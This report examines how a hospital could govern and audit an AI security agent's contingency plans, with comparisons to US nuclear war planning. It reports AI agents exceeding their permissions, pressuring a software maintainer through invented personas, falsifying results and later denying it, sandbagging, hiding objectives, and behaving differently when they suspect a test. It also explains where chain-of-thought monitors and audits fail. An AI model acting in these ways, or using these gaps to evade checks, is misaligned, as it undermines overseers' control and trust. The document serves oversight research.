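Registration keeps most of the readiness that a ban gives up. The agent can prepare for attacks its managers never imagined, and the managers can read its plans while there is still time to object. An honest agent also has a safe way to report what it has prepared. If the managers later find a plan that is missing from the register, they know the agent either broke a clear rule or failed to recognise its own plan.

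The main drawback of a register is the time it takes to read. If the agent registers 40 plans a week and each takes half an hour to read properly, someone must spend 20 hours a week on them. An alarming plan can go unnoticed in a long register, especially if its entry is vague. And managers who see an entry and do nothing may seem to have approved it, much as officials approved SIOP-62 in 1960 without having studied it. The mandate should therefore state that registering a plan does not give the agent permission to carry it out.

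Commissioning plans gives the managers more control over what the agent plans for. They might ask for a plan against ransomware that has reached two sites, and the agent would prepare only that plan. But they would be less ready for attacks they had not thought of, and they would have to keep commissioning plans as threats changed.

A plan that the managers requested can also include steps they didn't ask for. They might request a ransomware plan and receive forty pages, one of which has the agent disabling an outside company's server. That step would be harder to notice than a plan in a separate file, because it is inside a document the managers requested.

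The United States commissioned its nuclear war plans, and its leaders still had trouble getting the plans they wanted.

### McNamara's five options

In 1961 Robert McNamara's Pentagon set out to replace SIOP-62's single massive attack with a choice of attacks. McNamara and his deputy wanted options that would hold some forces in reserve, avoid cities and leave out whole countries. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) is an internal account of how the planners in Omaha handled that request.

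General Power, who directed the target staff, told the Joint Chiefs that he thought the existing guidance was good enough. In July 1961 he proposed to begin the next plan under the old instructions if new ones did not arrive by 1 August. The Chiefs asked him to wait. The new guidance reached Omaha on 30 October and gave the planners five options to prepare.

| Option | When the president could use it | What it attacked |
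|---|---|---|
| I | Before an expected enemy attack | Nuclear forces |
| II | Before an expected enemy attack | Nuclear forces and other military targets outside cities |
| III | On warning that an attack had begun | Nuclear forces |
| IV | On warning that an attack had begun | Nuclear forces and other military targets outside cities |
| V | On warning that an attack had begun | All of these, plus military targets, industry and government controls in cities |

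The president could also withhold attacks on China or on any of the Soviet Union's satellite states. SIOP-62's options, by contrast, had differed mainly in how much warning they assumed.

Other parts of the guidance worked against the change. The Chiefs asked for a 90% expectation of severe damage to bomber bases, missile sites and other parts of the enemy's nuclear forces. They set no maximum, so planners with weapons to spare could aim higher. Options I and III consisted entirely of these targets, so even the smallest attack a president could choose would be built to the 90% standard, which could mean several weapons for one target. The Chiefs also told the planners to resolve any conflict over assigning forces by emphasising option V, the largest.

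By August 1962, when SIOP-63 took effect, the commands had committed 3,419 weapons to it, compared with 3,267 for a fully prepared attack under SIOP-62. The two counts may not cover the same forces, but they provide no evidence that the new plan was smaller.

The finished plan also broke the Chiefs' own limits on radiation doses in friendly, neutral and satellite countries near the targets. The planners chose smaller weapons and raised the height of the explosions as far as they could, but the fallout was still too high under some conditions. The Chiefs approved the plan anyway on 19 June 1962. They asked Omaha to keep trying and had their own staff re-examine the limits.

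While the planners worked, a liaison group regularly briefed the Chiefs in Washington, and its head assured them that the target staff had made a great effort to follow the guidance. He was probably right. The planners produced five options and kept the damage high because the Chiefs had asked for both. Checking whether they had obeyed each instruction could not reveal that the instructions conflicted. McNamara, who received a partial presentation the day after the Chiefs approved the plan, later praised Power and his staff.

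The guidance for the next plan, SIOP-64, kept the five options and raised the required damage expectancy to 95% for the most important nuclear targets, according to a June 1964 review by the Joint Staff, the officers who work for the Chiefs (National Security Archive, 2018). The Joint Staff recognised that such high requirements might use weapons inefficiently and recommended more specific instructions. In 1969 the smallest option still used about 1,750 weapons.

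McNamara later told a biographer that he and the president could have improvised a smaller attack in a crisis. He also conceded that he "never did modify the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives".

### Nixon's seven-year wait

Richard Nixon received his first SIOP briefing at the Pentagon on 27 January 1969, a week after he took office. Using declassified documents, Burr (2005) reports in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* that the briefing startled Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. They did not think that anyone would believe a threat to carry out the plan's nuclear attacks, or that a president could use them in a crisis over Europe, the Middle East or Asia.

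The Air Force cut the passage on the options from the released text of the briefing. Figures survive for 1971, when the five options used between about 3,200 and 4,200 weapons. If these figures and the one for 1969 are correct, the smallest option nearly doubled in two years. The 1971 count includes each warhead on missiles that carried several, which may explain part of the increase.

Kissinger began asking for smaller options almost at once. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs reported that the SIOP was fine as it was and that changing it would weaken it. In March 1970 Kissinger, acting for the president, flew to Omaha to learn more. General Bruce Holloway, who by then led both SAC and the target staff, reported afterwards that the briefings had gone well. He added that his staff had "deliberately" not gone into certain aspects of the plan, and Kissinger left without knowing what they had omitted.

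A Pentagon panel developed the idea of limited nuclear options in 1972, and an interagency review endorsed it the next year. In August 1973 Kissinger told the military to start planning as though the president had already signed the order. The director of the Joint Staff warned him that expanding the options could take up to two years. Nixon signed the order, National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), on 17 January 1974. It called for a wide range of limited options that could show an enemy both seriousness and restraint. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, issued more detailed guidance in April, and the plan based on it, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976.

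Seven years had passed since the briefing, five of them before Nixon signed a directive, so most of the delay occurred in Washington. SAC's commander had said in April 1973 that designing limited options would require a presidential directive, and it was reasonable for him to want one.

There were also technical obstacles. One Pentagon study found that American command centres could carry out a prepared attack but lacked the equipment and protection to manage a limited nuclear war. SAC's commander doubted that Soviet leaders in a crisis would see an attack of more than a few missiles as limited. A president could not have solved either problem merely by ordering the planners to try harder.

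But Schlesinger's guidance gave detailed requirements for the larger attacks and described the limited ones, which Nixon and Kissinger most wanted, only in general terms. It also allowed a damage expectancy of up to 90%, and more for some attacks.

Later presidents had similar trouble. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, found that the plans developed "without reference to" the guidance that Presidents Carter and Reagan issued on sparing cities and on limited options. He blamed the planners' isolation in Nebraska and the absence of civilians who could check the plans against presidents' guidance. Civilians in the Pentagon gained some control in the mid-1980s, but a thorough civilian review came only after the Cold War.

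The government has not released the main documents on this period, so outsiders cannot check how far the plans departed from the guidance. Burr's description would be too strong for SIOP-63, because the planners followed McNamara's guidance on the plan's form and built the options he wanted, though the plan remained massive.

The hospital managers could make the same mistake by telling their agent to be 90% sure of containing any ransomware within ten minutes. The agent can nearly always become surer by disconnecting more sites, so this instruction gives it a reason to plan for disconnecting all of them. The managers need to set a maximum for disruption as well as a minimum for protection, and decide which limit takes priority when the agent cannot meet both. Then they need to check whether the finished plan is what they wanted, even if it complies with everything they wrote.

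### What today's rules cover

Several existing sets of rules could serve as the starting point for a planning mandate, though most of them deal more with what an AI system does than with what it prepares.

Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers fully autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence, recommend targets or give a commander a ranked list of possible actions. These systems have escaped much scrutiny because a human still makes the decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that by the time the human decides, the system has already selected which options the human will see.

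A decision-support system can have a standing plan without controlling any weapon. Suppose one is set to list a strike on a certain radar station as its first suggestion whenever enemy ships leave port. A commander would still have to order the strike, but might well accept the suggestion with only a few minutes to decide. The directive wouldn't cover this plan. Its 2023 text also exempts cyberspace capabilities, so it wouldn't cover a military version of the hospital agent either.

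Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. The extended directive would require the military to name an accountable person for each engagement in which AI helps choose the target, have operators review every target an AI system generates, and keep readable records of the system's reasoning. Those records could help an overseer find a plan. But operators would review targets only after the system had produced them, and a plan might exist for months before then.

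Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft that the company opened to public consultation in September 2026, sets rules for the company's own models. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, published in THE Journal the same month, reports that a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

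The preference for failure would help with part of the hospital agent's plan. If the managers had forbidden action against other people's computers, an agent that followed the code would leave the outside server alone, even if the ransomware then spread. But the code would not rule out a plan to disconnect every emergency department at once, because that plan would not work around any rule the managers had written. The ban on hidden reasoning is more directly useful, because an agent that reasoned about a plan would have to do so openly. The ban would help less with a tacit plan, which may involve no reasoning until the trigger occurs.

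OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the instructions a model receives, putting the company's own rules first, then those of the businesses that build on the model, then the user's. A 2025 revision added that an agent should work within an agreed scope, which covers the smaller goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop for approval. The hospital managers could use that list almost unchanged. Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the models should avoid drastic or irreversible actions and be open about their reasoning and about how they expect AI systems, including themselves, to behave.

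That last request comes closest to a duty to report contingency plans, since an agent with a plan presumably expects to carry it out. It is still a general principle, with no deadline and no register for the agent to fill in. A principal who wants to see an agent's plans should ask for them specifically.

Models do not always act on the principles they express. Fortune (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found agents acting against real people and organisations during its tests. In the worst incident, an agent submitted harmful code to an open-source software project, then invented several online personas to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute said nobody had specifically prompted the agent to behave this way.

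*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario. The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attacked just as often when the testers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how they would behave outside one.

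The institute ran the original test with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, and an explicit prohibition might have worked better than a fact about the target. Even so, the result is a good reason not to rely on an agent's agreement with its mandate. The hospital agent might explain every rule correctly and still have a plan that breaks several of them.

### A mandate for the hospital agent

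The hospital group should probably combine the three policies. Plans that could interrupt patient care are few and serious, so the managers can commission those and read them closely. Small, reversible measures are too numerous to commission, so registration suits them better. A ban makes sense for action against other people's computers, because the managers have no authority to permit it.

They might write:

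1. You may prepare plans to protect our own network. Do not prepare any action against a computer, account or service that belongs to someone else.
2. Wait for our written request before you prepare a plan that would disconnect a site, lock out clinical staff or do anything we could not reverse within an hour.
3. You may prepare smaller plans without asking. Enter each one in the plan register within 24 hours, with its trigger, actions, targets and stopping condition. Do the same when you change a plan.
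4. A plan's place in the register does not give you permission to carry it out.
5. For every plan, state the largest number of sites, logins and machines it could affect. Then state what would happen if it ran at the same time as the other plans in the register.
6. No plan, and no combination of plans, may disconnect more than two sites at once or any emergency department. If you cannot stop an attack within these limits, keep to the limits and tell the duty manager.
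7. If two of our instructions conflict, choose the course that disrupts patient care least and report the conflict.
8. If you find a plan in your notes that is missing from the register, or notice that you always respond to some condition in the same way, report it. We will not treat a prompt report as a breach.
9. The head of security will read each new entry within a week and ask a senior doctor about any that could affect patients.

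Doctors should help set the numbers, since security staff may not know how long a ward can manage without its records. The managers should also run simulated attacks to test the two-site limit, because the agent may have tendencies it cannot recognise or report.

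## Finding the plans an AI system holds

The mandate requires the hospital agent to register its plans, but the register may be incomplete, so the managers also have to search for plans themselves. They can list what the agent has stored, question it, read its reasoning, stage emergencies for it and examine the inside of the model. An administrator can draw up the list in a day or two, while examining the model takes specialists with full access to it. It makes sense to start with the easier methods, because the managers can use the results to decide where to apply the harder ones.

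### Listing what the system has stored

The administrator lists the agent's saved notes, scripts, scheduled jobs, accounts, permissions and messages to other agents. The list should come from the computers themselves, since an agent asked for it would leave out anything it had overlooked.

Each kind of item can expose a different part of a plan. A scheduled job contains a trigger and an action, and a script may contain the address of its target. Permissions limit what any plan can do, including a tacit one. If the agent has no means of revoking doctors' logins, it can't carry out a plan to revoke them.

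That limit holds only while the agent keeps to its own permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company replayed about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. In another, a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code tests. The model gave the helper every available permission, switched off human approval of its actions, and scheduled it to run. Such cases were rare, with 34 serious flags in all. An administrator who listed scheduled jobs and their permissions would have spotted the helper at once.

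Overseers need logs to learn how an item got there and what the agent has done with it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that most agents' logs lack the detail for this. A log may record that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the result. Logs often omit retries, fallbacks and approvals too, so a reader can't tell whether a step never happened or wasn't recorded.

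They also show how one missing detail can prevent an auditor from telling whether an agent followed a rule. When an auditor checks a rule against a log, the verdict can be "complied", "violated" or "undecidable". Each rule needs certain fields, and if even one of them is absent from every relevant entry, the verdict is undecidable, however many events the log contains. For example, the hospital's mandate forbids preparing action against other people's computers. If the log records that the agent wrote a script but omits the script's target, the auditor can't tell whether the agent obeyed.

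The log also has to be trustworthy. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that if someone later changes an entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. Nian and colleagues report that checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is short enough even for a fast-moving defender.

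A good inventory should find most written plans. It can't find a tacit plan, and it can miss a written one whose parts look harmless separately, such as a list of sites in one file and a disconnect command in another.

### Asking the system

The managers can simply ask the agent what it would do. One question is rarely enough, because a model's answer depends on the wording. They might ask:

- what it would do if ransomware reached two sites
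- under which conditions, if any, it would disconnect an emergency department
- what a second copy of itself would do in the same situation
- which of its likely responses are missing from the register.

Overseers should put the same questions to the system and to a fresh copy that has no saved notes. If both describe the same planned response, it probably comes from the model, in which case deleting the notes will not remove it.

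Asking a model directly works surprisingly well when nothing in its training discourages an honest answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that models with hidden behaviours often admitted to them when asked, and stopped doing so only after the researchers trained them further. This is another reason for the hospital's promise not to treat a prompt report as a breach.

An AI system can still give false answers when questioned. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave the model a simulated research task. The model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. OpenAI reports that when asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

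An honest agent may also be wrong about itself. Its answer is a prediction of its own behaviour, which the managers can test in a simulation. If the agent predicts that it will isolate two sites but isolates five, the managers have found a tendency that its answer missed.

### Reading its reasoning while it works

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer can read it or have another model monitor it. In the hospital, a monitor might catch the agent writing that it will cut off every site if a third one shows signs of infection.

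Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for this kind of monitoring:

1. The model writes its reasoning down and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. People can read the text.
3. The text reflects the computation that the model actually performed.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour when the text reveals it.
5. Reading the text improves on watching the model's actions alone.

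The third condition, which researchers call faithfulness, can fail in several ways. A model may choose an answer first and then produce a plausible justification. It may need to write text to compute the answer, even though the text doesn't describe the computation. Or the wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. No single test covers all three failures, so researchers plant hints to see whether the reasoning mentions them, alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and reword it to see whether performance drops.

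The best-known test with hints is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where a model used the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. The questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed to write out much reasoning, so these figures probably understate how much a reader would learn from reasoning on a hard task.

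In the same year, OpenAI researchers also found that penalising a model during training for writing down bad intentions can teach it to hide them and misbehave anyway. The hospital managers should therefore avoid training their agent on whether its reasoning looks acceptable.

Even an accurate account of a model's reasoning is of little use if the monitor cannot judge that reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked three OpenAI models to judge other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. For one model's analyses, they agreed with human labels 42% of the time, whereas answering "correct" every time would have scored 53%. Across three models, the judges identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.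 In one case, they unanimously accepted a technically impossible explanation of a memory error.

In the same work, a monitor could detect when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning added nothing measurable. The models in both experiments were fairly small by current standards, and better judges would presumably make fewer mistakes. The hospital should still check its monitor on examples with known answers before relying on it.

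The reasoning of the strongest models became harder to read in 2026. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed compared with earlier models, mostly because Astra wrote shorter and less informative reasoning. The company also measured how well its models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters. A model that can control its reasoning could in principle tailor it for an overseer. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

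Other companies reported milder forms of the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 treats the model's control over its reasoning and its skill at covert side tasks as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible and informative.

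A principal can oversee a model better by watching its actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage a simulated copy of the company's systems. Astra almost never evaded a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions and was tuned to catch as much as possible. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task required. The danger lies mainly in tasks that a model can do without written reasoning, and Astra can do many more of those than earlier models could.

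That gap is a problem for contingency plans. Isolating a machine takes one command, and a model with a settled tendency to isolate machines may not need to reason before issuing it. An agent also has little reason to write about ransomware when there is no sign of an attack. Its reasoning is most likely to reveal a plan when it is preparing for an attack or believes it is under attack.

### Running simulated emergencies

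The managers can create that second occasion by attacking a copy of the agent in a replica of their network and varying details such as the number of infected sites or the time of night. If the agent disconnects every site as soon as a third site is infected, they have found both an action and its trigger, even if the plan is tacit.

A single detail in a test's instructions can greatly change how a model behaves. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. A tester who had tried only the stricter wording might have concluded that the model almost never attacks outside targets.

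Choosing the scenarios is the hard part, because the managers don't know which trigger they are looking for. A fixed set of tests covers only what its designers thought of. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to search for rule-breaking by talking to a larger one. The larger model was a flight-booking agent with eight tools and 20 rules, such as asking for confirmation before changing a booking. The small model could see only the conversation, and was rewarded more during training for finding a new kind of breach than for repeating an old one.

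In 50 test conversations, the trained auditor triggered breaches of 12 of the 20 rules, while a larger but untrained model triggered breaches of 7. Under stricter scoring, the best of the trained auditors triggered breaches of 11 rules, and a fixed test suite found breaches of only one. A hospital network under attack is far more complicated than a booking desk, so adaptive testing is more valuable there but also harder to do well.

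Testers need many runs to find rare behaviour. If Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of runs, as it did in Apollo's test, a tester who ran the task 100 times would have about a 16% chance of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance would take about 1,760 runs. The managers can do that many only if software runs the simulations and picks out the worst ones for people to read.

The more basic difficulty is that a model may realise it is in a test. Suppose the agent recognises a share *a* of simulations as tests. Let *r* be the rate at which it breaks the two-site limit when it takes the emergency for real, and *s* the rate when it thinks it is in a test. The managers will observe a rate of

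(1 − *a*)*r* + *as*

If *r* is 20%, *s* is zero and the agent recognises half of the simulations, the managers will see it break the limit in 10% of runs. If it recognises 90% of them, they will see it do so in 2%. The observed rate can also be too high, because an agent that believes nothing is at stake may be more reckless than it would be in a real hospital.

Models often mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. In Apollo's tests, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 27.7%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra either way. The testers could not rule out that Astra behaved differently because it suspected a test, though the suspicion alone doesn't prove that it did.

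These percentages miss any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of audit transcripts, there were signs inside the model that it considered it might be in a test.

Realistic simulations help keep a model from suspecting that it is being tested. OpenAI built its replay of coding tasks from real conversations, and Astra voiced suspicion in 9.6% of those tasks, well below the rate in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on only the tasks where neither had voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, so the suspicion it voiced doesn't explain its better record. The hospital could similarly build its simulations from recordings of its own network traffic.

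### Looking inside the model

Anyone with full access to a model can inspect its parameters and internal activity, and researchers have found plans there. The clearest case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Planning ahead helps because boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a neural network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error, without being programmed to plan. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to make predictions about each square from the network's internal activity. The probes predicted whether the player would later step onto the square and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and which way the box would go. Together, these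 predictions mapped the network's intended route before it made the moves.

The researchers then changed the internal activity to represent a different route, and the network tended to follow the new one. This step matters because a probe can pick up information that a network never uses. Li and colleagues had this problem with their security models. Their probes could tell from a model's internal activity whether its reasoning included steps such as identifying a flaw, but a classifier that read only the text did about as well. They got stronger evidence by interfering with the activity that one probe had picked out, which changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they interfered in random directions.

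Language models also plan, at least over short distances. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

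These experiments show that a network can hold a plan nobody wrote and that people can sometimes read and change it. The methods are still far from able to find the hospital agent's plan. The Sokoban researchers knew what the plans would be about and could draw them on the puzzle's small grid. The Anthropic team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

Both teams also studied plans that were active at the time. A standing plan for ransomware may produce no distinctive activity until the agent meets something like ransomware. In that case, an engineer would have to simulate a ransomware attack and look inside the model while it responds. Besides observing the agent's behavior, the engineer could see what it was preparing to do next, or whether it suspected a test.

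A hospital that rents its model from a developer can't do any of this alone, because it has no access to the model's internals. It could ask the developer to run the tests or to give an outside evaluator access.

### What auditing games have found

To test these methods, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. In an auditing game, one group trains a behaviour into a model and another group tries to find it.

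Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic grader used in its training, even by exploiting the grader's mistakes, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's parameters and training data.

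Anthropic later gave the same task to AI investigators. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single investigator succeeded 13% of the time. When many worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success.

Testing one model with one secret gives little evidence about other cases. *AuditBench*, published in February 2026, includes 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. All the main models started from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess,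 using a milder and a stronger method, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, used whatever extra tool the researchers had given it, and submitted ten guesses. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
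|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many samples of what the model expects users to write | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many answers for which the investigator's tool wrote the first words | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from a general-purpose automated audit | 30.9% |
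| Conversation, plus adjustments to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to generate many different inputs. When the investigator had to think up the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. The investigator never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the attempts that offered it. Some tools made matters worse. For example, the adjustment for honesty led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on those.

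The training method made as much difference as the tool. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had milder training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confession, and on those models no tool beat ordinary conversation with the model by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools for examining a model's internals helped somewhat with the easiest group, but on average they lowered the success rate on models with the stronger training.

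The behaviour most like a contingency plan had a narrow trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, but when the investigator had the model generate user messages, many of them claimed to be from Anthropic employees. This revealed the trigger, and with the milder training against confession, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on the other. A hospital might likewise have its agent's model write typical security alerts and see which threats keep appearing.

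*AuditBench* gives no rate of false alarms, because every model in it had something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models as well. Two of its five models sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests, unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless, but their builders had given them habits that looked suspicious. In the first round, the investigators spent 160 hours of work without training the models. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and flagged all three harmless models, so they classified one of the five correctly. In the second round, they could train the models on a few correct answers. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly.

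Investigators do much better when a model makes no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two models that had no such training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher with two hours to study the results identified all five models correctly. The auditor's own summaries and average scores pointed to only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the clear evidence it had recorded against the other two in individual ones. The hospital managers should therefore read their agent's worst simulations in full, since an average over thousands of runs could hide the one in which the agent cut off the emergency departments.

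### From implanted behaviours to self-made plans

In all of these games, people planted the behaviour, which makes it possible to count successes. But a plan that an agent forms for itself could be easier or harder to find.

Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small part of a model in ways that researchers can often read. A tendency that developed gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out and therefore harder to detect. But most of these models were trained to keep their secret. The hospital agent was not, and if it left a plan off the register by oversight, it may describe the plan as soon as someone asks. Taylor and colleagues add that training a behaviour directly into a model removes the chance of catching it in the model's written reasoning, whereas a model that worked out its own strategy might reveal it there.

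The games are most useful for comparing audit methods and exposing weak ones. If a method can't find a simple implanted plan in a model that isn't hiding it, the managers have little reason to trust the method when it finds nothing in their own agent. Finding the implanted plan is weaker evidence that the method will work on their agent, because the agent may hold a kind of plan that nobody thought to implant.

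There is some evidence that audits find behaviour nobody planted. Anthropic used one of its automated auditors on Claude 4 before release and found, among other things, a tendency to drift into spiritual talk, which the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. Nobody knows what share of such tendencies the audit missed, since there was no list of them to check its findings against.

The hospital could run a small game of its own. One engineer would give some copies of the agent a known plan, such as disconnecting the pharmacy when a particular file changes, and leave other copies alone. Colleagues who didn't know which were which would then audit them all. If they found three of five planted plans, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The exercise would still be a useful check on the audit and would show how often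 the auditors raise false alarms.

### What a clean audit is worth

A principal can combine these rates into an estimate. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that the agent has an unreported plan. Let *d* be the chance that the audit detects such a plan if there is one, and *f* the chance of a false alarm if there is none. After a clean audit, the probability that there is a plan is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

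Suppose the hospital managers put *p* at 10%, *d* at 60% and *f* at 5%. Of 1,000 hospitals in the same position, 100 would have an agent with an unreported plan.

| Audit result | Hospitals with a plan | Hospitals without one | Chance of a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any audit | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One clean audit | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Two clean, independent audits | 16 | 812 | 1.9% |
| One audit that reports a plan | 60 | 45 | 57% |

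One clean audit cuts the probability that the agent has hidden plans by a little more than half. That is useful, but it would be a mistake to tell the hospital's board that there are none. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memo on testing AI for American defence and intelligence agencies, warns that absence of evidence "is not strict evidence of absence". It recommends also testing whether the safeguards around a model would contain the harm if the audit had missed something.

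The result depends heavily on the detection rate. With the 22.2% average from the hardest *AuditBench* models and the same 5% false-alarm rate, a clean audit would lower the probability only from 10% to about 8.3%.

A positive finding would also leave only a 57% chance that there was a plan, so the managers should take it seriously but look for confirmation. False alarms make up so many of the positive findings because most of the hospitals had no plan to find. In the first round of the sandbagging game, the investigators were at least as likely to flag a model that wasn't sandbagging as one that was, and a positive report from an audit like that would be no evidence of a plan.

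### Why repeated audits are seldom independent

The 1.9% figure assumes that the second audit has a 60% chance of catching a plan that the first one missed. The chance is usually lower, because whatever hid the plan from the first audit is still there. The agent may respond to a trigger that neither audit simulates, or recognise both sets of simulations as tests. The second team may also have read the first team's report and looked in the same places.

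If the second audit caught only a quarter of the plans that the first one missed, 30 of the 40 hospitals with a plan that passed the first audit would also pass the second. Two clean results would then leave a probability of about 3.6% that a hospital has a plan. If the second audit made all the same mistakes as the first, the probability would stay at 4.5%.

For example, Anthropic's AI investigators tended to fixate on early hypotheses. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed about 43% of the time, but Anthropic's system needed many investigators to reach 42%. Part of the shortfall may have come from the step that combined their findings, since it had to pick out the right answer from among the wrong ones.

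Changing the method often helps more than repeating it. On one version of the *AuditBench* models that were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, the investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary conversation and in 15 of 16 with either of two other tools. No tool was best for everything. With the general-purpose audit summaries, the investigator identified models that deferred to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but identified models that withheld information to protect animals in 37 of 64, down from 60.

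The hospital should therefore have different people do the second audit, using different tools and scenarios, and not show them the first report until they finish. An AI auditor should preferably be a different model from the agent, because a copy might share the habits it is supposed to detect. Admiral Burke had a similar worry in 1960 about letting the target staff in Omaha test its own war plan.

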